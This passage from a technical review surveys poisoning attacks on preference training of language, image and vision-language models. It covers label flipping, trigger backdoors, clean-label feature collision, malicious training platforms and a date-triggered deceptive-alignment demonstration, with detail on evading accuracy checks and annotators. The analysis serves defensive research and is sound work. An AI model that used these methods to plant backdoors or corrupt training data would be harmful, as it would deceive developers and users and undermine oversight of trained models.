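For a given target, richer features never lower the minimum amount of poisoned feedback an attack needs and may raise it, so a more detailed frozen encoder may help the developer. Training the encoder as well removes that protection in the worst case, because the attacker can then aim for the features that require the least poisoned feedback. Kusaka and colleagues consider this worst case too pessimistic, since real training may never produce those features. Image datasets have the redundancy that the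 method needs. A scorer with 3,072 features, the same number as Phi-3.5-mini, would have about 190 Pick-a-Pic comparisons per feature.

An attack may also need far fewer people than the number of poisoned pairs suggests. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that one dishonest annotator can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group, however many honest annotators there are. In their example, the annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The proof covers a constructed worst case for one method of combining different people's preferences, so it does not show that one annotator could ruin an ordinary dataset.

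### How far the results reach

The table lists the main assumptions and how well they fit large image generators and vision-language models.

| Assumption | Used by | Large image and vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards or policies are weighted sums of fixed features | Nika and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Kusaka and colleagues in their main results | Fits a reward model with one trained layer on a frozen encoder; fails for the policy itself |
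| Feature norms are at most 1 | Nika and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Rescaling can achieve this for a frozen encoder; a neural policy has no equivalent limit |
| The attacker knows the data, features and training method | All three | Possible with public data and a public encoder; unlikely for an outsider attacking a closed pipeline |
| The attacker can construct any feature difference | Nika and colleagues | Hard to do exactly, because the outputs must also look like genuine images or answers |
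| Training reaches a single best solution | Nika and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Fails, because neural networks have many possible end points |

An attacker who knows less than the theory assumes needs at least as many flips, so lower bounds still hold. Upper bounds may not, because the attacker may be unable to carry out the attack used in the proof.

The loss of linear features is more serious. Yang and colleagues show that in a neural policy, a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount changes as the model trains and has no fixed upper limit. One flip might therefore shift the gradient by more than 2β, so a developer who relied on the figure of 100 could overestimate how many flips an attacker needs. For image generators, Diffusion-DPO also departs from the theory because it does not use exact output probabilities.

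The closest match is a reward model that trains a single layer on top of a frozen encoder. The shift is again fixed, at v instead of βv, so the number of flips needed to reach a given set of reward weights is at least half the norm of the corresponding gradient. The theory covers only the reward model and doesn't show how far reinforcement learning would then move the policy. It also doesn't cover the Qwen scorers that learn from individual ratings, because they use a different loss.

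These counts don't apply to an attacker who alters only the images, not the labels. For that case, Jian and Yang derive a condition under which the model's preference reverses, assuming smooth functions and training by gradient descent.

Even where the assumptions hold, the label-flip bound applies only to one exact target policy. An attacker who only wants strawberries in pictures of fruit would accept any of the many policies that produce them. To rule out the attack, a developer would need the minimum over all those policies, which could be far lower than the figure for a particular one.

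## Poisoning experiments on text models

Theoretical bounds on the number of poisoned pairs apply to simplified models, so researchers test real models by training them on poisoned preferences and comparing them with models trained on unpoisoned data. Most of these controlled experiments used text alone, and the early ones mainly tested whether such attacks were possible. In 2023, for example, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a trigger through poisoned feedback, for which they had to poison roughly 5% of the data.

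Three other studies give the attacker different powers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an annotator who flips labels using a method called RankPoison. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies an outsider who adds pairs to a public dataset. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compares the vulnerability of 22 models to two attacks.

| Study | What the attacker could change | Models trained | Poisoned preference pairs |
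|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels only | LLaMA-7B, with a reward model and reinforcement learning | 5% of a dataset of 330,000 pairs |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Complete pairs, plus examples for the supervised training that comes first | FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion parameters), with a reward model | 3,500 pairs added to 349,000 (1%), or 2,000 added to about 44,000 (4.6%) |
| Fu and colleagues, planting a name | The prompt and the chosen answer | 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with DPO | 3% of 160,800 pairs |
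| Fu and colleagues, lowering quality | The prompt and the label | The same 22 models, with DPO | 5% of 61,966 pairs |

### What an attacker can do with labels

Wang and colleagues used an attack called RankPoison to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by length. The attack considered only pairs in which annotators had rejected the longer answer. From these, it chose pairs with a large gap in length but a small gap in quality, as judged by a reward model trained on clean data, and flipped their labels.

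The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the honestly trained model to 73% of test questions, compared with about 50% expected if the two were equally wordy. Its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers picked the same number of pairs at random from those with a longer rejected answer, the figures were 57% and 74 tokens.

Careful selection also made the attack harder to notice. It raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random selection raised it to 13.7%, and the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell by only one percentage point. At a poison rate of 1%, though, RankPoison no longer beat random selection on both length and harmfulness.

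A version of the attack with a trigger was less precise. Wang and colleagues flipped labels only on questions containing "How", and the model then gave longer answers to 70% of questions that began with the word, but also to 54% of other questions.

The main limitation is that this attacker sees the whole dataset and can flip any label in it, whereas a real annotator sees only the pairs they receive, few of which may suit the attack. The researchers also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters. Later work by Kusaka and colleagues, however, showed that such an attack can sometimes work with fewer flips.

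Fu and colleagues used a similar selection rule to damage one quality of a model's answers, such as helpfulness, whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They chose pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed in the target quality, swapped the labels, and added the phrase to the prompts. On the scale of a public reward model, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model attacked, but honesty never fell by more than 12.

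Both attacks exploit close comparisons, where honest annotators are most likely to disagree, so an inspector who rechecks those labels will find few that are plainly wrong.

### What an attacker can do by writing answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a particular name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative way. Their attacker used a language model to write answers that resembled the original chosen answers but included the name. The attack used no trigger, so it could affect any answer.

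They trained the policy with best-of-N, in which the policy writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy trains on the selected answers. They repeated this three times and counted an attack as successful if mentions with the intended sentiment kept rising and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers.

By that measure, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks with a positive message, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers praised the target. Attacks with a negative message were less effective, and in five of them at most 3% of the top-ranked answers carried the message. The most successful attacks might also be the easiest to discover, because people would quickly notice a model that praises Coca-Cola in nearly every answer.

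The poisoned reward models' accuracy on honest test pairs stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss the poisoning. Yet on the smaller dataset, they scored the attacker's answers above the original chosen answers in 80% to 95% of comparisons on average, depending on the sentiment, compared with 14% to 31% for an honestly trained reward model.

This attacker had more access than the 1% poison rate suggests. On the larger dataset, the attacker also supplied 5.1% of the examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. This helped because best-of-N can only choose among answers the model already writes. Attacks succeeded whenever the model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers before best-of-N began.

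Baumgärtner and colleagues also had an unpoisoned reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers. The reward model rarely picked an answer that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. An attacker who can poison only one of the two stages may therefore struggle. The study covered one policy model and did not test other forms of reinforcement learning.

In their version, Fu and colleagues tried to make the name appear only when the prompt contained the trigger. They tested four names, one at a time, and measured how much more often each appeared than in a model trained on unpoisoned data. The average increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally.

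Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. For both Yi-1.5 models, it was below 3 points. Test results for one model therefore do not reliably predict those for another, even within the same family.

A poisoning attack can also look weak because its trigger was poorly chosen. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla only 6 percentage points more often when the trigger was an ordinary question, but 97 points more often when it was an out-of-place word in capitals. A developer who tested only the first trigger would have thought the model fairly safe.

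Poisoning could also affect a model's responses to triggers that were not in the training data. In one experiment, the poisoned pairs carried the year 2024 or 2025 and the unpoisoned pairs 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and 27 for 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training, it was 28 and 32. Fu and colleagues present this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently afterwards. However, the model extended a pattern in the dates, which is weaker evidence for deceptive alignment than if it had worked out for itself when to misbehave.

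### How the effect grows with the poison rate

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found what they call a log-linear relationship. The logarithm of how often the planted name appears rises in a straight line with the poison rate r:

log(frequency) = a × r + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the name. For Phi-2 and the name Tesla, a is 93.94 and b is −7.22. With no poisoning, the formula gives a frequency of 0.07%. Each extra percentage point of poisoned pairs multiplies the frequency by about 2.6, so it reaches 0.19% at a poison rate of 1% and 1.2% at 3%. The last figure is close to the 1.3-point increase measured in the main test.

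They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but their formula gives little support for this. For Phi-2, a poison rate of 0.1% raises the frequency only from 0.073% to 0.080%, and the large absolute increases come at higher poison rates.

The fit also forecasts poorly. For Llama-3-8B and the name Trump, it gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a poison rate of 3%. At the same rate, it gives 6.5% for Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, although the main test found an increase of 65 points. The formula may describe part of a curve, but a developer should not use it to calculate a safe poison rate.

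Later work has not produced a common threshold either. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that 0.5% poisoned data was enough to make models trained with DPO produce harmful answers when a trigger appeared, while PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, required 4% or more. The experiments used Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. This result favours PPO, whereas Nika and colleagues' theoretical comparison favoured DPO.

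### Why a learned preference may not change the output

A newer experiment found a much weaker effect with far more poisoned data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who publish training data that raises a model's score on a popular test, which gives developers a reason to use the data. With supervised training and poison rates of 2% to 10%, attack success ranged from 82% to 100% across 30 combinations of task, model and scenario.

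The next experiment used DPO, with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the planted behaviour was to express a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed such a view and the rejected answer gave similar information without it.

On new prompts about AI, attack success rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Yet both models had learned the poisoned preference. After training, Pythia gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%.

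Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that this may happen because DPO trains a model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one, which doesn't require making the chosen answer more likely. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the chosen answer and 1 in 1,000 for the rejected one. Training then cuts the rejected answer's probability to 1 in 100,000 and leaves the chosen answer's unchanged. The chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one and, with β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49. But the model still writes the chosen answer as rarely as before, because the probability that the rejected answer lost has gone to answers outside the pair.

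The loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. For example, if the chosen answer's probability halves while the rejected answer's drops to 1 in a million, the loss falls to 0.43. In supervised training, by contrast, the loss falls only when the model becomes more likely to write the example answer.

The models may also have learned the training pairs without applying the same preference to new prompts. Wu and colleagues measured the preference on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts, so their figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. They ran each configuration once, so it is unclear how much of the gap between Pythia and Qwen is due to chance.

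Both models also scored higher on a helpfulness test, Pythia by 1 point and Qwen by 18, so the poisoned dataset would have looked useful to a developer. The honest 90% of the pairs may account for the gains, but the experiment included no comparison with DPO on honest data alone.

DPO is still vulnerable to poisoning. Fu and colleagues also used it, and some of their attacks succeeded almost every time with only 3% of pairs poisoned. Their attack trained the model to mention a single name in response to a fixed phrase, which may be easier to learn than an opinion about a broad topic. They also tried five versions of the preference loss on Llama-2-7B. Answer quality fell by an average of 30 points with standard DPO and 23 with IPO, a variant intended to reduce overfitting. It fell by 29 with rDPO, even though rDPO is designed to cope with wrong labels.

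### When the training platform is the attacker

All these attackers had to get poisoned material into someone else's pipeline. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) instead considered a developer who gives clean preference data to a malicious training platform, which could be an online service or a tampered copy of open-source software.

The platform first runs a classifier over the user's preference pairs to find those on the attacker's chosen topic. If it finds any, it flips the labels on some or all of them, trains a reward model on the altered data, and uses that model to train the policy. Users whose data doesn't include the topic get a model trained on unaltered data, so the platform can keep a good reputation.

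*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which victims train on corrupted data with their own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure. An attack by a dishonest platform counts as model poisoning, even if the platform only flips labels. The platform could also alter the loss or the finished model, so the label-flipping experiment covers only part of what such an attacker could do.

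In the experiment, the user wanted a model that produced less hate speech, and the platform worked against that goal. The classifier flagged 25% of the dataset's 6,192 pairs. Entezami and Naseh flipped between a quarter and all of the flagged pairs, or about 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. They trained two small reward models and used them to train three versions of GPT-2, the largest with 762 million parameters.

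Flipping every flagged pair lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and the other's from 66.7% to 63.4%. When half of the flagged pairs were flipped, the second model's accuracy was still 66.0%. A user who had no model trained on unpoisoned data for comparison would probably not notice the lower accuracy.

The effect on the policies is harder to interpret. An honestly trained reward model generally gave their answers lower scores, but the pattern varied between models. Entezami and Naseh did not have people rate the answers, and they acknowledge that a reward model may miss part of what people care about. Their results show that the attack changed these small models, but not clearly how much more hate speech the models produced.

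Checking the dataset would not expose this attack, because the user's own copy is still correct. A better test would be to hold back some pairs on sensitive topics and see whether the platform's reward model ranks them correctly. Since the flipped labels all concern one topic, errors should show up more clearly in accuracy on that topic than in overall accuracy.

### What carries over to images

The training losses carry over most directly from text models to image models. A flipped label affects reward models for images and text in the same way if both use the Bradley–Terry loss. Diffusion-DPO also compares two outputs, so an image generator might learn to avoid the rejected image without producing more images like the chosen one. Researchers have to check newly generated images to find out whether an attack worked, since success on the training pairs may be weak evidence.

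Baumgärtner and colleagues' smaller dataset had about 44,000 pairs and the Rapidata image dataset has 44,900, so poisoning a given share of either takes about the same number of pairs.

Some image attacks may be easier to start than text attacks. Pfizer is irrelevant to most text answers, but an image generator asked for fruit probably draws strawberries fairly often without any poisoning, and a biased reward model can reinforce those images.

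Text experiments reveal much less about attacks that alter the material itself. Changing a text normally means changing its words, which a careful reader can see. Invisible characters are an exception, and Wu and colleagues used them as a trigger in supervised training with 86% success. But almost all of those characters disappeared when they had language models paraphrase the poisoned examples. In an image, an attacker can slightly shift the brightness values of thousands of pixels without any visible change.

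These text experiments also did not test the weakness that a public, frozen visual encoder creates, because Wang et al. and Baumgärtner et al. trained their reward models from language models, with no separate image encoder for an attacker to exploit.

An attacker targeting a vision-language model could flip labels or rewrite answers, much as in these experiments, but could also make invisible changes to the images in the prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest that their attack might extend to such models, but they have not tested it.

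## Poisoning experiments on image generators

Duan and colleagues describe BadReward as the first attempt to poison the preference training of an image generator. Earlier attacks targeted the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a generator learns to imitate captioned pictures. BadReward links a trigger in the prompt to a visual concept. For example, a prompt that mentions a cat might produce a cat in anime style even though the prompt didn't ask for that style.

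The study has two versions with very different experiments. The first, from June 2025, tested attacks on two older generators and reported success rates of up to 100%. The revised version tests attacks on newer generators, using developers' current training methods.

| | June 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Generators attacked | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD Turbo | SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
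| Preference training | DDPO and SDPO, two reinforcement-learning methods | DPO and GRPO |
| Trigger-concept pairs | Three | Six |
| Poison rate in the main tests | 3% | 2% |
| Attacker's control of labels | Presented as a clean-label attack | Separate label-controlled and clean-label settings |
| Evidence that people overlook the changes | Measures of image similarity | A blind study with three annotators per pair |

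In the first version's main results, three attacks that made SD Turbo add eyeglasses to pictures of old people succeeded 92%, 97% and 100% of the time. A separate test of the disguise lists the same three figures as the success rates before the poisoned images were disguised. After disguise, the rates were 77%, 73% and 83%. The main results therefore seem to come from images in which the eyeglasses were plainly visible, so they provide little evidence of how well a hidden attack would work.

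### What the attacker controls

The label-controlled attacker marks an image that openly shows the concept as preferred, as in the earlier example with strawberries.

A clean-label attacker has to achieve the same effect through honest annotators. The attacker alters the better-looking image in each pair so that the reward model's encoder represents it much like an image of the concept. When annotators pick that image for its quality, the reward model learns to reward the concept.

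The attacker does not need to do anything more once the reward model is trained. The generator produces new images, some of which really contain the concept, and the poisoned reward model scores those too highly.

### How feature collision works

The alteration is called feature collision, and it comes from research on image classifiers. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for an image whose pixels are close to those of a harmless picture, so that people label it correctly, but whose features are close to those of a different picture. Such images exist because some pixel changes that people barely notice have a large effect on an encoder's output.

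A frozen encoder makes the consequences easy to work out. Write f(image) for the encoder's output. The trainable part of the reward model receives only f(image) and the prompt, never the pixels. If the altered picture has exactly the same features as a picture of the concept, the two are interchangeable during training:

loss on the altered pair = loss on a pair that openly shows the concept

A perfect collision would therefore make the clean-label attack equivalent to the label-controlled one, but real collisions are imperfect. Suppose the reward model is a single layer on top of the encoder, and the alteration moves the features 80% of the way to the concept. Each pair then changes the concept's score about 80% as much, so the attacker needs roughly a quarter more pairs for the same total effect. The drop from 92–100% to 73–83% in the first version of BadReward is consistent with imperfect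 collisions weakening the attack but preserving most of its strength.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested poisoning with and without a frozen encoder. In the first test, they trained only the last layer of a classifier to tell dogs from fish and kept the other layers frozen. One altered image among 1,801 training images made the classifier mislabel a chosen test picture in all 1,099 attempts, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The test was unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every one of them.

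They then trained all the layers of another classifier on a different dataset. Attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time, even with about 50 altered images each. They traced one altered image through training and found that the early layers had changed so that the network represented it like the ordinary picture it appeared to be, which undid the collision. Updating the encoder therefore makes feature collision harder, though the experiment doesn't show how much harder for a reward model.

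The attacker also needs to target the right encoder. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable against models whose parameters the attacker knows, and treats differences between encoders as an obstacle. The target is the reward model's encoder if the developer uses reinforcement learning and the generator's own encoder if the developer uses DPO, but the attacker may not know which method the developer uses. Feature collision also failed on the vision-language models that Jian and Yang attacked.

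These alterations vary in size, though people often describe them as invisible. Shafahi and colleagues kept their success rate of 100% when they allowed each pixel value to change by at most 2 on a scale of 255. Jian and Yang allow changes of up to 8. The first version of BadReward reports similarity scores of 24 to 28 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of about 10 to 15. A careful inspector could notice changes this large in smooth areas such as sky or skin, so the claim that nobody would notice needed a test with people, which the revision added.

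### How GRPO amplifies a small bias

As Duan and colleagues argue, even a slight bias can grow as the reward model scores new images in each round of reinforcement learning. DPO does not involve this repeated scoring.

GRPO adds a second kind of amplification within each step because it divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this calculation for image generators. If four images score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, and only the last shows the attacker's concept, that image gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.90.

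The size of the bias cancels out of the advantage. If k images in a group of G show the concept and all G would otherwise score the same, each of the k has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), whether the reward model adds 0.01 or 0.40 to their scores. This is √3 for one image in four, the 1.73 above, and 1 for two in four.

Images for the same prompt usually differ in quality too, which dilutes the effect. With scores of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.51, the last image's advantage is only 0.11, about one-sixteenth of what it would be without those differences. But differences in quality favour the concept in some groups and count against it in others, so they largely cancel over thousands of groups, while the bias always acts in the same direction. If training lasts long enough, the bias can therefore matter even when it decides almost no individual comparisons.

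The same thing happens with scorers that nobody has poisoned. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call it an "illusory advantage" (this is a different Wang from the RankPoison study's). They found that reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and that the size of the training update is inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation. In their experiments, training against HPSv2 produced oversaturated colours, and training against UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark pictures while the scores kept rising. BadReward depends on the same mechanism to pick up a deliberately planted bias.

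Adjusting the division by the standard deviation, or discarding prompts whose images score almost the same, can reduce the amplification. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests these changes and shows mathematically that the division gives a biased estimate of the advantage. Without the division, the advantage in the example would be 0.0075 for the image that scored 0.51 and 0.30 for the one that scored 0.90, so a small bias would stay small.

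Wang and colleagues instead replace scores with win rates, the share of the other images in the group that each image beats. They describe this as robust to small biases, which is plausible for random scoring errors but less so for poisoning. If a poisoned model prefers the concept whenever two images are otherwise close, the image with the concept beats all three others. Its win rate is 1, and if the others have win rates of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, its advantage is 1.34, which is less than 1.73 but still the largest in the group.

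The penalty that keeps the generator near its starting point is also weaker protection against poisoning than it seems. Liu and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty preserved image quality and slowed the rise in reward, but the reward still rose as high as it did without the penalty. This is desirable if the scorer is unpoisoned, but a poisoned scorer's reward partly reflects the attacker's bias, and a generator can add strawberries to a fruit bowl without moving far from its starting point.

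### Why a concept has to appear before it can spread

GRPO can reinforce only what the generator already produces, so the generator learns nothing about the concept from a group of four images if none of them shows it. It also learns nothing about the concept if all four images show it.

Suppose the generator shows the concept in a share q of its images for triggered prompts. The chance that a group of four contains some images with the concept and some without is

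1 − (1 − q)⁴ − q⁴

The share of groups that contribute to the attack is about 4% at q = 1%, 34% at 10%, and 88% at 50%. An attack on a rare concept therefore starts slowly, speeds up as the concept becomes more common, and slows again when nearly every image shows it. A developer who stops training early might see almost no effect from a reward model that would have done a good deal of damage later.

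Larger groups help the attacker. In a group of 24, a concept that appears in 1% of images has a 21% chance of appearing at least once. If only one image showed it and nothing else separated the images, that image would have an advantage of √23, or about 4.8. Developers choose the group size based on cost and stability, and probably few consider how it affects a rare bias.

Randomness also matters because training needs varied pictures, and an attacker depends on that variety as much as the developer does. Many current generators follow a deterministic path from initial noise to finished picture, so Liu and colleagues had to add randomness during training to get enough variety. They found that reducing the randomness greatly lowered training efficiency.

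### What happened to SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

The revised experiments test all 24 combinations of two generators, two training methods and six trigger-concept pairs, at a poison rate of 2%. Neither generator had any reported preference training, so the experiments add a preference-training stage rather than attack one that the developers are known to have used.

For prompts that contain the trigger, Duan and colleagues measure how often the reward model favours images with the attacker's concept (the reward control rate) and how often the finished generator's images show that concept (the concept appearance rate).

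A high reward control rate is necessary but not sufficient for the attack on GRPO to work, because it measures only which image the reward model prefers, not whether the generator produces the concept. The poisoned pairs corrupted the reward models' judgments, but the generators then varied widely in how often they produced the concept.

In the most successful case, the concept appeared in 96.88% of the images. The attempt to make cats appear in anime style largely failed, with rates of 1.95% and 15.62%. These percentages match 248, 5 and 40 images out of 256. If each rate came from 256 images, chance could shift it by up to about six percentage points in either direction, far too little to explain the difference between success and failure.

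The failure with cats fits the arithmetic for GRPO. When a prompt asks for a cat without mentioning style, the generator nearly always draws a photorealistic one, so the poisoned scorer has very few anime-style cats to reinforce. Adding an object such as a strawberry to a fruit bowl is a much smaller change from what the generator already draws. The text experiments suggested another reason DPO can fail, which is that a model can learn to avoid the rejected output without producing more outputs like the chosen one. A security test that used only anime-style cats would have made the pipeline look fairly safe.

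An appearance rate is hard to interpret without the rate for a generator trained on unpoisoned data, since some old people in pictures wear glasses anyway. The first version's results on 100 new prompts per attack show how much both rates can vary. Three generators produced the poisoned images, in which the concept was apparently visible.

| Trigger and planted concept | Generator attacked | No poisoning | Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Images from SDXL | Images from CogView4 |
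|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Old", eyeglasses | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 11% | 81% | 34% | 69% |
| "Old", eyeglasses | SD Turbo | 10% | 85% | 80% | 89% |
| "Attractive lady", black skin | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 13% | 76% | 34% | 80% |
| "Attractive lady", black skin | SD Turbo | 14% | 90% | 41% | 75% |
| "Traffic accident", blood | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8% | 59% | 33% | 67% |
| "Traffic accident", blood | SD Turbo | 2% | 75% | 6% | 11% |

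In the last row, the attack raised the rate by 73 points with one source of images and by 4 with another, even though the trigger, concept, victim and poison rate were the same. It isn't obvious in advance which images will work, so a developer who simulates an attack should use several sources.

The attacks were also more successful on prompts from the training data, averaging 78% success across the 18 attacks, compared with 60% on new prompts. They still worked when prompts used expressions similar to the trigger, which a filter that blocked only the trigger word would miss. When Duan and colleagues replaced triggers with such expressions, for example "elderly" for "old", the success rates fell by 7 to 22 percentage points but stayed at least 3.8 times as high as without poisoning.

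The first version also varied the poison rate between 1% and 3%. Attacks generally worked better with more poison, but some worked better at 1% than at 2% or 3%. The results have no error bars, and reinforcement learning can vary a good deal from run to run, so I would not treat 2% as a threshold.

Some poisoned generators changed in ways the attacker had not intended. One began to produce comic-book pictures after 600 training steps, and another put far too much blood in its pictures. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs training to stop after the concept becomes common but before the pictures become strange, and the developer decides when to stop.

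### Poisoning fine-tuning instead

An attacker might do just as well by poisoning the earlier fine-tuning stage. Duan and colleagues compared BadReward with two attacks of this kind in 12 settings, one for each trigger-concept pair on each generator. BadReward had the higher rate in seven settings, the fine-tuning attack had the higher rate in four, and they tied in one.

This lead is small. If the two approaches were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven of the 11 untied settings about half the time by chance. The comparison also uses the better of DPO and GRPO for BadReward and the stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks. An attacker can in principle choose the fine-tuning attack, but cannot choose whether the developer uses DPO or GRPO. If the developer used only one of them, BadReward might win fewer than seven settings, but could not win more.

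A better argument for attacking preference training is that it usually comes last. Duan and colleagues show a case in which preference training on clean data weakened an association that an attacker had planted during fine-tuning. Most pipelines have no later stage that could weaken an association planted through the preference data.

The evidence for this weakening covers a single trigger, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds generally. A reward model trained on honest preferences would not necessarily penalise a planted concept that looks good and suits the prompt. The RLHF penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point even helps the attacker here, because the starting point is the poisoned model. Honest preference training might reliably remove planted concepts that people dislike but leave the others mostly intact. Developers would need to test it on several triggers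 before relying on it as a cleaning step.

### Whether annotators notice

The clean-label attack works only if honest annotators prefer the altered image, so Duan and colleagues ran a blind study in which three annotators judged each pair. By their combined verdicts, the annotators chose the altered image in 91.67% of pairs and flagged 0.83%.

The first figure depends on combining three opinions on each pair. Individual annotators chose the altered image between 78.33% and 89.17% of the time. In a pipeline that collects only one judgment per pair, 11% to 22% of the poisoned pairs would get the opposite label and push the reward model away from the concept, each roughly cancelling a successful pair. With 900 altered images, or 2% of the Rapidata dataset, and the annotator who chose the altered image least often, about 705 pairs would help the attacker and 195 would hurt, a net gain of 510.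 With the combined verdicts, the net gain would be 750. Developers pay for several opinions on each pair to improve quality, but doing so makes this attack stronger.

The percentages are consistent with annotators having flagged one of 120 pairs. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be above 4%. Even the reported rate may be riskier for the attacker than it sounds, since about seven of 900 images would be flagged. A developer who investigated those images and traced their source could find the rest, unless honest images caused so many false alarms that nobody investigated.

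Three annotators are also a narrow sample of the people paid to label images. Professional inspectors with large screens might notice more than these three did, while hurried crowdworkers on phones might notice less.

### Getting the images into the pipeline

The clean-label attack requires more access than the term suggests. In these experiments, the attacker supplies whole pairs of pictures, and honest people choose only the label. Each altered picture has to appear with a prompt that contains the trigger and beside a picture that annotators like less. If a developer pairs images at random, some altered pictures will lose to better ones, and those pairs will work against the attack.

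That is realistic for a dataset that accepts complete contributions from outsiders, but much less realistic when developers generate their own images. An insider who could place altered images in the developers' pipeline might find it simpler to change the labels.

The other big assumption is white-box access to the encoder, which is doubtful for scorers whose developers train every parameter. The label-controlled attack does not depend on the encoder in this way, so dishonest annotators remain a risk even after a developer replaces a frozen scorer.

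Most of the target concepts in the revised experiments are harmless, and it is hard to say whether this makes the results overstate or understate the risk. Harmful concepts may be harder to plant. A generator that has learned to avoid gore rarely produces it, which leaves GRPO with little to reinforce, and other scorers or safety filters may penalise it. The first version did plant blood and a racial association, with results from 6% to 90% on new prompts, but in older generators. On the other hand, an attacker may want something that looks harmless. A particular brand of drink on every café table would pass safety filters and could be worth a lot of money to its maker.

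## Poisoning experiments on vision-language models

In October 2026, Jian and Yang published DPOison-VL, a clean-label attack on vision-language models trained with DPO. They kept every question, answer and label correct and altered only the photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

In the earlier example, the photograph shows a blue car and the chosen answer is "blue". Yet after training on enough of these pairs, the model answers "blue" for red cars in unaltered photographs.

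### How a picture of a blue car changes the answer for a red one

The attacker faces a problem with two levels. The developer trains the model with DPO on all the pairs, clean and poisoned, in the normal way. The attacker has to choose the pixel changes in advance so that this training ends as favourably as possible:

attacker: choose the pixel changes that make T as low as possible after training

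developer: choose the parameters that minimise the DPO loss on the clean and altered pairs

The preference margin T measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer over the attacker's answer on a sample of red-car photographs. T starts above zero. If it falls below zero, the model favours the attacker's answer on average.

Solving this problem exactly would mean retraining the model for every set of pixel changes the attacker considers. Jian and Yang look at a single training step instead. Let g_t be the gradient of the margin and g_p the gradient of the DPO loss on the altered pairs. Training moves the parameters against g_p, so a step of size η has roughly this effect:

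change in margin ≈ −η × ‖g_t‖ × ‖g_p‖ × cosine of the angle between them

If the gradients have lengths of 2 and 1, the cosine is 0.5, and η is 0.1, the margin falls by 0.1. If the gradients are at right angles, the margin doesn't change. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels to make the cosine as large as possible, which is called gradient alignment. The picture still shows a blue car, but training on it pushes the parameters in the direction that makes "blue" a more likely answer for red cars.

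A correct label offers no protection against poisoning. The label determines which answer training favours, but the image affects which parameters change to favour it.

Jian and Yang altered between 1,090 and 1,195 pairs for each task, estimated how much one training step on each pair would lower the margin, and kept the pairs with the largest estimated reductions. The car-colour attack used about 614 pairs made from at most 232 photographs, so some photographs appeared in several pairs. This repetition would not reveal the attack, since the clean dataset also has more than two pairs per image.

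### When the preference reverses

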